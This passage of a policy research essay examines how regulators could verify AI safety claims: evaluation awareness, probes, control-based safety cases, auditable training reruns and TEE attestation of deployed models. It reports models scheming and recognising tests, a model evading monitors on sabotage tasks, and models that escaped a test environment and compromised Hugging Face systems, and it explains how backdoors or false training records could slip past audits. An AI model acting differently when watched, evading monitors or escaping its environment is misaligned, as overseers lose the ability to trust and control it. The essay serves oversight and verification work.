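Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proved a formal version of this, assuming that the tests are finite and that the model detects some signal correlated with being tested and can change its behavior in response. Under those assumptions, an evaluator who sees good behavior can conclude that the model belongs to the group of models that behave well in the test, but can't tell which member of the group it is. Santos-Grueiro also trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when the signs of a test were explicit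 and to behave differently when they were only implied. This shows that ordinary training can produce such a model, but it is little evidence of how often one would arise by accident.

The argument holds for a model that always recognizes tests, but a model that sometimes mistakes a test for real use can be caught. Suppose a model with a hidden aim makes this mistake in one test out of ten, and misbehaves in one out of every hundred situations it believes are real. It will fail about one test in 1,000, so about 3,000 clean tests would be decent evidence that a model is not of this kind. Ruling out a model that recognizes tests better would take far more, about 3 million if it mistakes only one test in 10,000 for real use. Both numbers assume that the tests include the opportunities the model would exploit, such as access to its own weights.

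### Models that recognize tests

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this for 12 models. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including chats and longer programming tasks. They showed each model the transcripts and asked up to five questions about whether each one came from a test, choosing the questions that worked best for that model. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

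Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest among that company's models, and all three companies have released stronger models since. Li and colleagues built on an earlier benchmark from *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025). On that benchmark, the best of nine models scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts through tools. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the transcripts and questions differ.

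A model that scores 0.89 still makes many mistakes, but it would rarely get caught if it misbehaved only when it was almost certain that the situation was real. This caution would make it miss many opportunities to misbehave.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly. A model that can recognize a test when asked may never think about it unprompted, so in that sense the scores are an upper limit. However, the scores are reliable only if the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public collections, which may not match any company's traffic.

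Other researchers have looked for signs that models recognize tests without being asked. Li and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80%. In October 2025, Anthropic decided not to publish full results from one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, including a blackmail scenario, because the model had clearly recognized the tests. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company as saying it didn't trust the results to represent real extreme situations.

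A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six open-weight models from four families and found that all of them represented tests and real use differently somewhere in their internal activity. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company found internal signs that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioral tests. The model voiced suspicion in 1.1% of conversation turns and showed only internal signs of it in another 6.5%, so an evaluator reading only the text would have missed most of it. A further 9.4% of turns were unclear.

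Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely tell tests from real use internally, but that this had so far affected its behavior only modestly. Recognition can also make behavior worse, because a model that believes a scenario is fictional may misbehave on the grounds that nobody will get hurt. Transformer reported that Apollo saw low rates of misbehavior in GPT-6 Astra but said they did not provide substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, given how often the model recognized the tests. OpenAI also amended its system card six days after release to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

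One remedy is to make tests more like real work. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is better evidence than a few invented scenarios, although it compares two models and doesn't put an upper limit on misbehavior by either. An evaluator with access to the weights can also suppress a model's internal signal that it is being tested, then repeat the test. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed how safely models behaved. If a model behaves worse with the signal suppressed, the original test made it look safer than it is.

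### Looking inside, and arguing from control

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that scores a model's internal activity for something like deception. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another experiment, researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and had several teams look for it. Teams with tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the training data.

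These results weaken the claim that hidden aims are undetectable, but in both cases the researchers knew what they had planted. Nobody can yet calibrate a probe on a confirmed hidden aim that arose on its own in a leading model. False alarms are also a problem. If a probe wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts, an honest model will get about 100 flags in 10,000 transcripts, and a model that deceives once in 10,000 will get about 101.

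Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot in which a developer submits three pieces of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the network to see which ones produce refusals, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would reproduce all three inside a TEE and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. They think the probe and smaller versions of the experiment are feasible now for models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but not for the largest ones. Their example claim, that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, is about behavior in a defined situation, so even a successful pilot would leave the question of hidden aims mostly open. They accept that the new evidence could be as fragile as the old, and call this the strongest objection to their proposal.

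A better reply is that a regulator may not need to know a model's goals. Developers can argue in a safety case that the model couldn't do serious harm in a particular deployment even if it tried, because it can't reach certain systems and a monitor would catch attempts at sabotage. Evaluators can test this by telling the model to cause as much harm as it can and counting how often it gets past the monitor. This largely removes the problem of a model hiding its goals, although it could still deliberately underperform in the test. Seth and Sankarapu answer that laws often concern the model itself rather than a deployment. But legislators can change the wording, and Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws be clearer about what each kind of evidence can establish.

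Arguments of this kind get harder to make as models improve. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The argument also fails for open-weight models, because users can remove the monitor. Still, it gives the regulator a claim that a test could disprove, unlike a certificate stating that a model has no hidden aims. No regulator should issue such a certificate on present evidence.

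Safety cases also need revising when something unexpected happens. In 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company explained in its August risk report that recent incidents involving models' behavior during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

### Whether outsiders can repeat the tests

All of this assumes that someone outside the company can see what the tests were. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that the most important safety claims are often the hardest to check. Companies usually publish enough for others to repeat an ordinary benchmark, but a claim that outside experts found the model gave no dangerous help with weapons may come with only a few paragraphs. They cite an index of developers' transparency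 that gave an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025, and found that no major developer adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data. If the two overlap, a model may pass by remembering the answers.

Even a relatively open release has gaps. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside organizations published evaluations. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues note that the company redacted important parts of the risk assessment and that outsiders couldn't repeat the tests behind its main safety claims. Their paper reviews what developers disclose without trying to repeat any tests, so it can't show how many of the published results are wrong.

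The missing information is often basic. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both the number of failures and the number of tests. None of the documents gave a measure of how closely related the prompts were. Without those figures, readers can't calculate even the simple bound above. In another case, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a harmful answer from Claude 2, an early model, which puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the company had sampled five answers to each prompt and didn't say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which would have been more useful because users receive individual answers.

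Companies also rarely say what test result would be unacceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

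Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make biological weapons could itself help someone make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure for research papers, which a certification scheme could borrow. Developers would publish harmless tests in full and show sensitive ones to approved reviewers in confidence. If they couldn't show a test to those reviewers, they could mention the result as background but couldn't use it to argue that a model was safe to release.

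## Checking how a model was trained

Evaluators can learn things from a record of a model's training that they may not learn from tests. If a model does well on a test, the evaluator may not know whether the model had already seen the questions, but a complete list of its training data would show whether it had. The list would also help evaluators decide what to test, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). For example, a model trained on a lot of code for breaking into computers should be given harder hacking tests. But the developer writes the record and could leave out anything that looks bad. A standard for the training stage therefore has to specify both what the developer must do and how an inspector can check the record.

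### What an inspector would look at

Under a training authorization, the developer would submit a plan before the run starts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a way to monitor large training runs, lists properties of a run that a government could regulate. They include the total compute, the data, the scores on agreed tests, and the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. A rule could combine these properties. For example, if a model's reinforcement learning on coding tasks has used more than a certain number of FLOP, the developer might have to stop training once the model reaches a certain score on a hacking test.

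The inspector would compare the training run with the plan, and some differences would be legitimate. When engineers at the company Gensyn trained a small language model called OPEN-1B, they noticed a growing instability after about 116 billion tokens (pieces of words) and had to change how the software scaled some of its numbers (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, *OPEN-1B*, 2026). An authorization that froze every setting would have prevented this repair. A sensible one would let developers make and report such repairs, but require them to get new permission before using more compute or a new kind of data.

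If the standard requires screened data, the inspector would look at the developer's filter and at samples of what it removed and kept, then run the filter again on the final dataset. Random samples aren't enough. If 1,000 documents in a billion contain instructions for making a pathogen, a random sample of 10,000 documents has only a 1% chance of including any of them. The inspector therefore has to search for such documents, but the search will find only the kinds its designers thought to look for. Comparing hashes with those of banned documents finds only exact copies, because changing one word changes the hash.

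When a model is tested at set points in training, the inspector needs both the score and the checkpoint, which is the saved copy of the unfinished model. An evaluator can then repeat the test or try harder to bring out a dangerous ability. The inspector also has to confirm that the checkpoint comes from the training run being inspected, because a developer could hand over a weaker model.

Checking that the weights are secure is more like an ordinary security audit. The inspector would look at who can copy the weights, how many copies exist and whether the access records are complete. The inspector could also hire people to try to steal the weights.

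Finally, the developer would keep a complete log. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that makers of aircraft software must already document their work so that auditors can trace it through the software's whole life. For AI, *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a log in which each entry records the step number, the documents used in that step, the current test scores and a hash of the weights. The entries form a chain of hashes, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. An auditor can recompute the chain and check that it begins with the agreed starting weights and ends with the finished model. This shows that nobody has edited the log, but the developer could still have written false entries.

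### Rerunning random segments

To catch false entries, an inspector can repeat part of the training. Anyone who has the weights at one point, the code and the next batches of data can calculate what the weights should be a little later. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer hashes the data, the code and the starting weights, and publishes the hashes or gives them to the regulator.
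2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and hashes each one. A checkpoint includes the weights and the running averages that the software uses to decide how far to adjust them.
3. The developer combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The developer publishes the final hash, and can later prove that a particular checkpoint was in the tree by revealing a few of the other hashes, about ten for a tree of 1,000 checkpoints.
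4. Only then does anyone choose which segments to check. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientific work, draws them using a random number that doesn't exist until after the developer has published the hash, such as the hash of the next block in a public blockchain.
5. The inspector checks the chosen checkpoints and data against the published hashes, reruns those segments, and compares the resulting weights with the ones the developer recorded.

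The order matters because a developer who knew in advance which segments would be checked could run those honestly and invent the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme for people who pay others to train a model, also requires the trainer to commit to the checkpoints before the draw, so that nobody can swap them afterward.

Suppose the developer falsified a fraction f of the segments and the inspector reruns k of them. The chance that all k reruns land on honest segments is (1 − f)^k, so the chance of catching the developer is 1 − (1 − f)^k. The arithmetic is the same as for clean tests of a model.

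| Share of segments falsified | 10 reruns | 30 reruns | 300 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

For a given share of falsified segments, the inspector's chance of catching one depends on how many segments the inspector reruns and hardly at all on the total number. If a run has 1,000 segments, rerunning 30 takes 3% of the original compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Google used to train PaLM, one of its leading models in 2022. If the developer divides the same run into 100,000 segments, rerunning 30 takes only 0.03%.

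However, shorter segments need more checkpoints. One copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 100,000 copies would take up 81 petabytes. *SciCheck* reduces the storage by drawing segments after each pass through the data, so that the developer can keep the checkpoints for those segments and delete the rest. A large language model may see most of its data only once, so its developer would need to hold the draws more often than once per pass.

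Shorter segments also don't help to catch brief cheating. If the developer falsified a single step, the chance of catching it is the share of the run that the inspector reruns, however the run is divided. This is a serious weakness, because a few documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when a user enters a particular phrase. But a company whose managers could go to prison may not want to take even a 3% risk of being caught for a small gain.

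### Why honest reruns don't match

Faithfully repeating a training run usually produces slightly different weights. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip divides a long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in a different order each time. These differences grow over a long run. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that two runs with the same settings can produce meaningfully different models for this reason alone.

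Inspectors can check training by rerunning short segments and accepting a small difference between the original and rerun weights. Choi and colleagues measure this error by dividing the distance between the two sets of final weights by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved by 10 units in both runs and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1%. Inspectors rerun an honest segment several times to see how much error is normal.

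A developer might be able to hide a change inside the permitted error. Choi and colleagues accept that their method can't detect small changes to the weights, which might be enough for a backdoor. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. They tried to plant backdoors and wrong answers in several models with the smallest possible change to the weights, and successful attacks needed changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But the researchers measured each change as a whole, and a developer could try spreading it over many segments.

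The alternative, deterministic training, makes every addition happen in a fixed order, so that an honest rerun gives exactly the same weights. It can be slower, especially for attention, the part of a model that relates the words in a text to each other. *DASH* (2026) reports that it can reduce the speed of calculating the adjustments for this part by up to 37.9%, and proposes a faster way to schedule the work. Training as a whole slows by less. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek built deterministic training into one of the leading open-weight models with little loss of speed. DeepSeek did this mainly to make faults easier to find, which suggests that other developers might adopt it without a law.

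A deterministic run repeats exactly on the same kind of chip but may not on another. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by calculating with extra precision and recording how some numbers were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights. Donaghy and colleagues went further with OPEN-1B, whose training steps anyone can repeat exactly on an Nvidia chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. This made training about five times as expensive, but a regulator can avoid most of the extra cost by using the same type of chip as the developer.

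### Forgeries and proofs

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia et al., 2021) introduced this kind of check to settle who owns a model. Whoever trained the model can produce the intermediate weights, the data and the settings. Faking these records would take a thief about as much computing power as the original training run. A regulator has a harder problem, because the developer did train the model and may have enough computing power to fake a different training record for it.

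Researchers soon found attacks on the scheme, including those in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). A forger can pick supposedly random starting weights that are already close to the finished model, or design data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues prevent both by deriving the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the forger changes one document, the order changes completely, so the designed data no longer works.

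Another test covers every segment. A language model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on, so an inspector can check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data listed just before it. In experiments on models with up to a billion weights, this test exposed invented checkpoints and skipped data. Together with the other new checks, it would use about 1.3% of the training compute. However, it can't detect data that the developer added without listing it, because the inspector doesn't know what to test for.

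Reinforcement learning is another gap. The model generates much of its own data during this training, so nobody can fix the data's order in advance. An inspector could still rerun segments from the log, but would lose the protection that a fixed order gives against designed data. Reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the best models' abilities, so a standard that verified only the main training run would leave out much of the training behind them.

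All these methods require someone to see the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid this. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers first measured which parts of training take the most computation to prove, and later systems such as Kaizen made it easier to combine proofs of many training steps. Another system, ZkAudit, lets an auditor ask questions about hidden data. In principle, a regulator could ask how many documents name a given pathogen and get a proven answer without reading any of them.

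These proofs are still far too slow. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite an estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that the proofs would multiply the computation needed for a large training run by about 500,000. At that rate, a month of training would take about 41,000 years on the same machines.

Their own design, published in June 2026, would prove only a random sample of the work. The developer hashes intermediate results during training, while a device on the network records the traffic between machines. When an auditor picks a step, the developer repeats it and proves that the results match both records. They expect the design to add 2–10% to the cost of training and a working prototype to take about three years. But nobody has built the whole system, and the design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which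 use only part of the network for each token. Several leading open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models.

### What working systems cost

The systems that researchers have built, including those of Jin and colleagues and the OPEN-1B team, are much smaller than the models a standard would cover. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) also tested a method that makes the developer's computers do most of the checking.

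| System | Largest language model tested | Extra cost for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion weights, fine-tuning only | 14–36% more training time, plus storage |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | About five times the cost |

Jin and colleagues designed their system for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they aren't allowed to see. It divides the training by network layer as well as by step, so that each piece is small enough to rerun inside a TEE. The TEE receives the weights, reruns the piece and reports only whether the result matched. Each check took 21 to 84 seconds for the language models. Training a small vision model entirely inside a TEE took about 31 times as long as training it outside one.

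Storage is a bigger problem. In its leanest setup, the system saved about 165 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples on the largest model. A million examples would need about 80 terabytes, although the company could delete the files after the audit.

Liu and Sharma's software records a compressed summary of the weights after every update and reruns a random 1% of updates during training. In tests, it caught nearly every attempt to add, remove or swap enough data to poison the model, but those changes were spread evenly through training. A cheat that affects only one update has a 1% chance of being caught, and one that affects about 300 has a 95% chance.

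The software also runs on the developer's own machines, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge its output. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose, a public leaderboard of research results. A regulator would want stronger protection against forgery by a company with billions of dollars at stake.

Checking OPEN-1B's training requires no allowance for rounding, so a change can't be hidden as a rounding difference. Donaghy and colleagues published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps, so that many volunteers can each check a few steps. But by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the model took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, or 1/2,500 of the EU's threshold. Nobody has publicly shown that these methods work on a training run above that threshold.

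### Runs that nobody declares

A developer could keep a perfect log of one run and secretly train a second model. To detect this, Shavit proposes that each chip save a hash of the weights in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would pick chips at random, and the developer would have to produce a training log that explains each hash. For a company with 100,000 chips, Shavit calculates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a hidden run of roughly 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run of about 10²⁶ FLOP would take only 60 inspections a year, because it occupies more chips.

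Without such chips, an inspector can check whether the company had enough spare capacity for an undeclared training run. A hundred thousand chips provide 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If declared work accounts for 71 million, the remaining million could supply at most about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on chips that perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is too little for a 10²⁵ FLOP run. The company might exaggerate how long its declared work took, but the inspector can check this by timing the reruns. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the total with power-meter readings, but lists this as an unsolved research problem.

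### An honest record of an unsafe model

Even a complete rerun would prove only that the developer followed the stated procedure. Baker and colleagues likewise point out that, with technical rules in general, someone still has to work out whether following them reduces the danger. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't remove a model's biases, though it shows which data could have caused them.

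Nobody can yet reliably predict from a dataset what abilities or aims a model trained on it will have. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Verifying every step of a training run therefore doesn't show that the resulting model is safe.

The record is still useful because it can expose particular lies. It can show that the developer used more compute than the authorization allowed, skipped the promised safety training, trained on the test questions, or taught the model to hide an ability from evaluators. Any of these could let a model pass a test it should have failed. If something goes wrong after release, investigators can also look for the cause in the training data.

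### What works with existing chips

A national regulator has some advantages over foreign inspectors. Shavit notes that governments can fine or prosecute companies and already require them to keep records, for example of financial transactions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, says in its *Summary* of verification methods that domestic companies are usually less willing to break the law than rival states are, so some of these methods would be excessive for them.

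Secrecy is also easier to protect within one country. To rerun training, two rival governments would need a data center they both trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes as hard to achieve. A national inspector could rerun it in the developer's own building, on the chips that did the original training. The weights would never leave the building, and the results should closely match the original ones. The inspector would need to control those machines during the check or use identical ones that belong to someone else.

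If the developer cooperates, approved plans, data screening, checkpoint tests, security inspections, published hashes and random reruns require no new types of chip. Baker and colleagues add staff interviews and whistleblower protection, which need no new technology and could reveal a secret training run missing from the logs. How well these two measures work depends on how many people know about the run and whether any of them will talk.

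New hardware matters more when the developer is willing and able to forge records. Shavit's snapshots need chips that run only approved logging software, and many chips already sold lack the necessary security features. In a 2025 version of their report, Scher and Thiergart estimate that logging weights on individual chips is one to five years away. Network monitoring devices could be added to existing chips sooner, but Baker and colleagues expect the strongest versions to need redesigned equipment around the chip.

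A regulator can require records now, without waiting for any of this. Developers already save checkpoints, and Choi and colleagues' method only requires them to also fix the starting weights and data order in a verifiable way and keep the random seeds, the numbers that determine the software's random choices. Hashes prove little if the developer creates them after learning what the inspector wants to check. Every large model trained without these records will be harder to audit later, even if the methods improve.

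## Checking that the certified model is the one in use

An honest training record ends with a particular file of weights, and evaluators test that file on some machine. Users send their requests to other machines and can't see what those machines are running.

The company may have innocent reasons to serve a model other than the certified one. It might store the weights less precisely to save memory, send easy questions to a smaller model, or try out a new version on 2% of its customers. It might also cheat, for example by giving evaluators a weaker model when they test for dangerous abilities.

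Models with identical weights can behave very differently with different filters, instructions and tools. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing (running software in TEEs), points to a recent incident at OpenAI. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for a cybersecurity test, and the models got out of their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. OPAQUE argues that written policies don't prove which controls were in force at the time. OPAQUE has a product to sell, but its argument is sound, so a check has to cover the whole system that answers the user.

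### From the test to the user

Suppose a company wants to certify a chat service that consists of a model, a filter that blocks requests about weapons, and standing instructions called a system prompt.

The company starts by listing a hash for each part of the system, including the software that runs the model and any tools it can use. The hashes are reliable, so the main danger is a missing entry. If the list leaves out a setting that turns off the filter, the company can change that setting and every hash will still match. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, reports that the security firm Trail of Bits stressed gaps of this kind when it audited WhatsApp's design for private AI. Timing also matters, because if the software compresses the weights after hashing them, the hash describes a different file from the one in use. The list can also be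 too strict. Many system prompts include the date, so a hash of the whole prompt would change every day, and the certificate has to specify which parts may vary.

Next, the evaluator runs the agreed tests in a TEE. Before sending anything, each side asks for an attestation and checks that the TEE is running the agreed program. Both sides have to trust the chip maker and trust that the program won't leak their secrets. A malicious test could leak the weights through its results, so the program should release little more than a score. This restriction suits fixed sets of questions better than expert attackers, who need to read the answers and adjust. The experts could still work over an encrypted connection to the TEE, which would sign the transcript.

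The TEE then signs the score together with the hashes and the test version, and posts them to a public log. The log should record the start of every test as well as the result. Otherwise the developer could stop a run that was going badly without the certifier ever knowing about it.

When the service opens, each serving machine loads the system inside its own TEE, computes the hashes again and attests to them. Whoever requests the attestation supplies a fresh random number, which the chip also signs, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation. But according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, attestation is typically a one-time event at start-up. Someone who later broke into the running software could swap a file, and the attestation would still look valid. The checker also has to reject machines whose built-in software has known security flaws, so somebody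 has to keep an up-to-date list of those flaws.

Finally, someone compares the serving machine's hashes with the ones in the log. A user's app can do this automatically each time it connects. Gloria Z describes services from Apple, WhatsApp and others that already work roughly this way, though they do so to prove that the company can't read people's messages. The user has to trust the app, which usually comes from the company under inspection, so a regulator would want an independent app or at least published code.

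A regulator who makes the comparison on users' behalf has a bigger problem, because an attestation covers only one virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share its hardware with others. The operator could run a different model in a second virtual machine without affecting the first one's attestation. Gloria Z calls this a "gaping hole" in plans to monitor whole data centers. For a public service, checks by users' own apps mostly solve this problem, because an app wouldn't connect to a machine that couldn't attest. These checks don't help when the company uses the model internally, since no outsider is connecting.

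### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system that covers most of this path. A TEE can first compress the model and sign a statement that the compressed version came from the original. A second program runs the tests and publishes the signed result. Once the model is in use, each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the test result. A user who gets a harmful answer could show this statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something.

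They tested the audit on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which are TEEs on ordinary processors. Memory was limited, so they stored each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. The model then answered 500 prompts from each of three test sets: multiple-choice questions (MMLU), news articles to summarize (XSum), and real messages to a chatbot, some of them attempts to get around its safeguards (ToxicChat).

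| | Compressed model in the TEE | Full model on a graphics chip |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

Using the TEE cost about 48 times as much as using the graphics chip. Most of the difference came from running on an ordinary processor, which was 21.7 times as expensive as the graphics chip even without a TEE. Adding the TEE slightly more than doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to reduce the total overhead to as little as five times.

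Even at the higher price, testing a model this small is affordable. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests without a failure. If the answers averaged 200 tokens each, these tests would use 6 million tokens and cost about $350 in the TEE. They would take one machine 38 days, or 38 machines one day.

The compression is a more serious weakness. The design lets a company serve the full model and offer the audit of the compressed one as an approximation. The TEE's signature proves that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In a separate comparison, versions stored in 2, 4 and 8 bits gave toxic answers to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts respectively. The similar rates are mildly reassuring, but 500 prompts are far too few to reveal a rare difference. A dishonest developer could also try to train a full model whose bad behavior disappears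 when its weights are rounded to compress it. For a certificate, the evaluator should test the exact version that users will get.

Later projects cover other steps. *Cove*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, says that each new combination of developer, evaluator and secret data has needed its own custom protocol. It breaks an audit into attested steps that people can recombine, and its published code runs a confidential benchmark on Intel's version of a TEE. *EnclaveX* (2026) extends attestation to the graphics chips. The processor checks the machine's built-in software, which checks the operating system. The operating system then requests attestations from the graphics chips and hashes the AI application as it runs.

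TRACE, a standard OPAQUE contributed to the Linux Foundation in August 2026, covers the parts of an AI system around the model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026), it produces a signed record of what software an AI agent ran, which policies applied and which tools it used. If a certificate allows chat but forbids access to a command line, this record could show a breach.

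### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A company could instead run the tests itself and produce a zero-knowledge proof that the answers came from the weights with the published hash. The evaluator then has to trust the mathematics and the software that checks the proof, but not a chip maker. The drawback is that the company sees the questions, which a TEE would hide, so it could more easily train the model to pass the tests.

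It is also much slower. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a summary of published figures, cites 150 seconds per token on one processor core for Llama-3 8B, which is the same size as the model in Attestable Audits. The TEE took about half a second per token on four cores. At 150 seconds each, the 6 million tokens above would keep one core busy for 28 years. The startup Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had made such proofs practical. Its system handles up to 16,000 tokens at a time, requires some rounding of the model's calculations, and so far has only early benchmark results from a single chip.

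Proving a random sample of answers would be more realistic. The company would publish a hash of every answer, and the regulator would then choose 300 answers to be proved. With 500 tokens per answer, this would take 260 cores about a day at the speed published for Llama-3 8B. The leading models are far larger, so proving their answers would take far more computation.

### TEEs on AI chips in 2026

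Newer hardware lets TEEs protect several linked AI chips at once, and a leading model needs several just to answer a question. This removes a common objection, that TEEs protect only one chip at a time, which Ansari called the central limitation as recently as April 2026. Nvidia's B200 and B300 systems protect up to eight linked chips and encrypt the traffic between them. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March that it had this working in production. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, treats a rack of 72 graphics chips and 36 processors as one protected unit, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*. The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production* reports that the system is already shipping to OpenAI, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Meta. Attesting all those parts together is still hard, and Nvidia listed it as a challenge in a talk at the June Confidential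 Computing Summit (2026).

Confidential computing can reduce speed very little. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in the confidential computing business. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) makes a similar comparison on an older chip.

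| Work | Chips | Speed lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, well-configured software | Up to eight B200s | 1–3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests, standard software | B200 | 30–40% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training | Eight B200s | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Answering requests | One H100 | 12–21% | Wang and colleagues |

The range is wide because encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each small command an ordinary processor sends the graphics chip, and the number of separate commands varies. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single step of generating text took 181 commands, and protection made the step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the commands, protection slowed the step by only 4%. A developer who objects that TEEs would slow its service by a third may therefore be able to fix the problem with better software.

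Neither team tested security. Asad and Grunseid assumed the protection worked, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with a standard security feature, Secure Boot, turned off. Nvidia states that its technology "does not certify a workload by itself."

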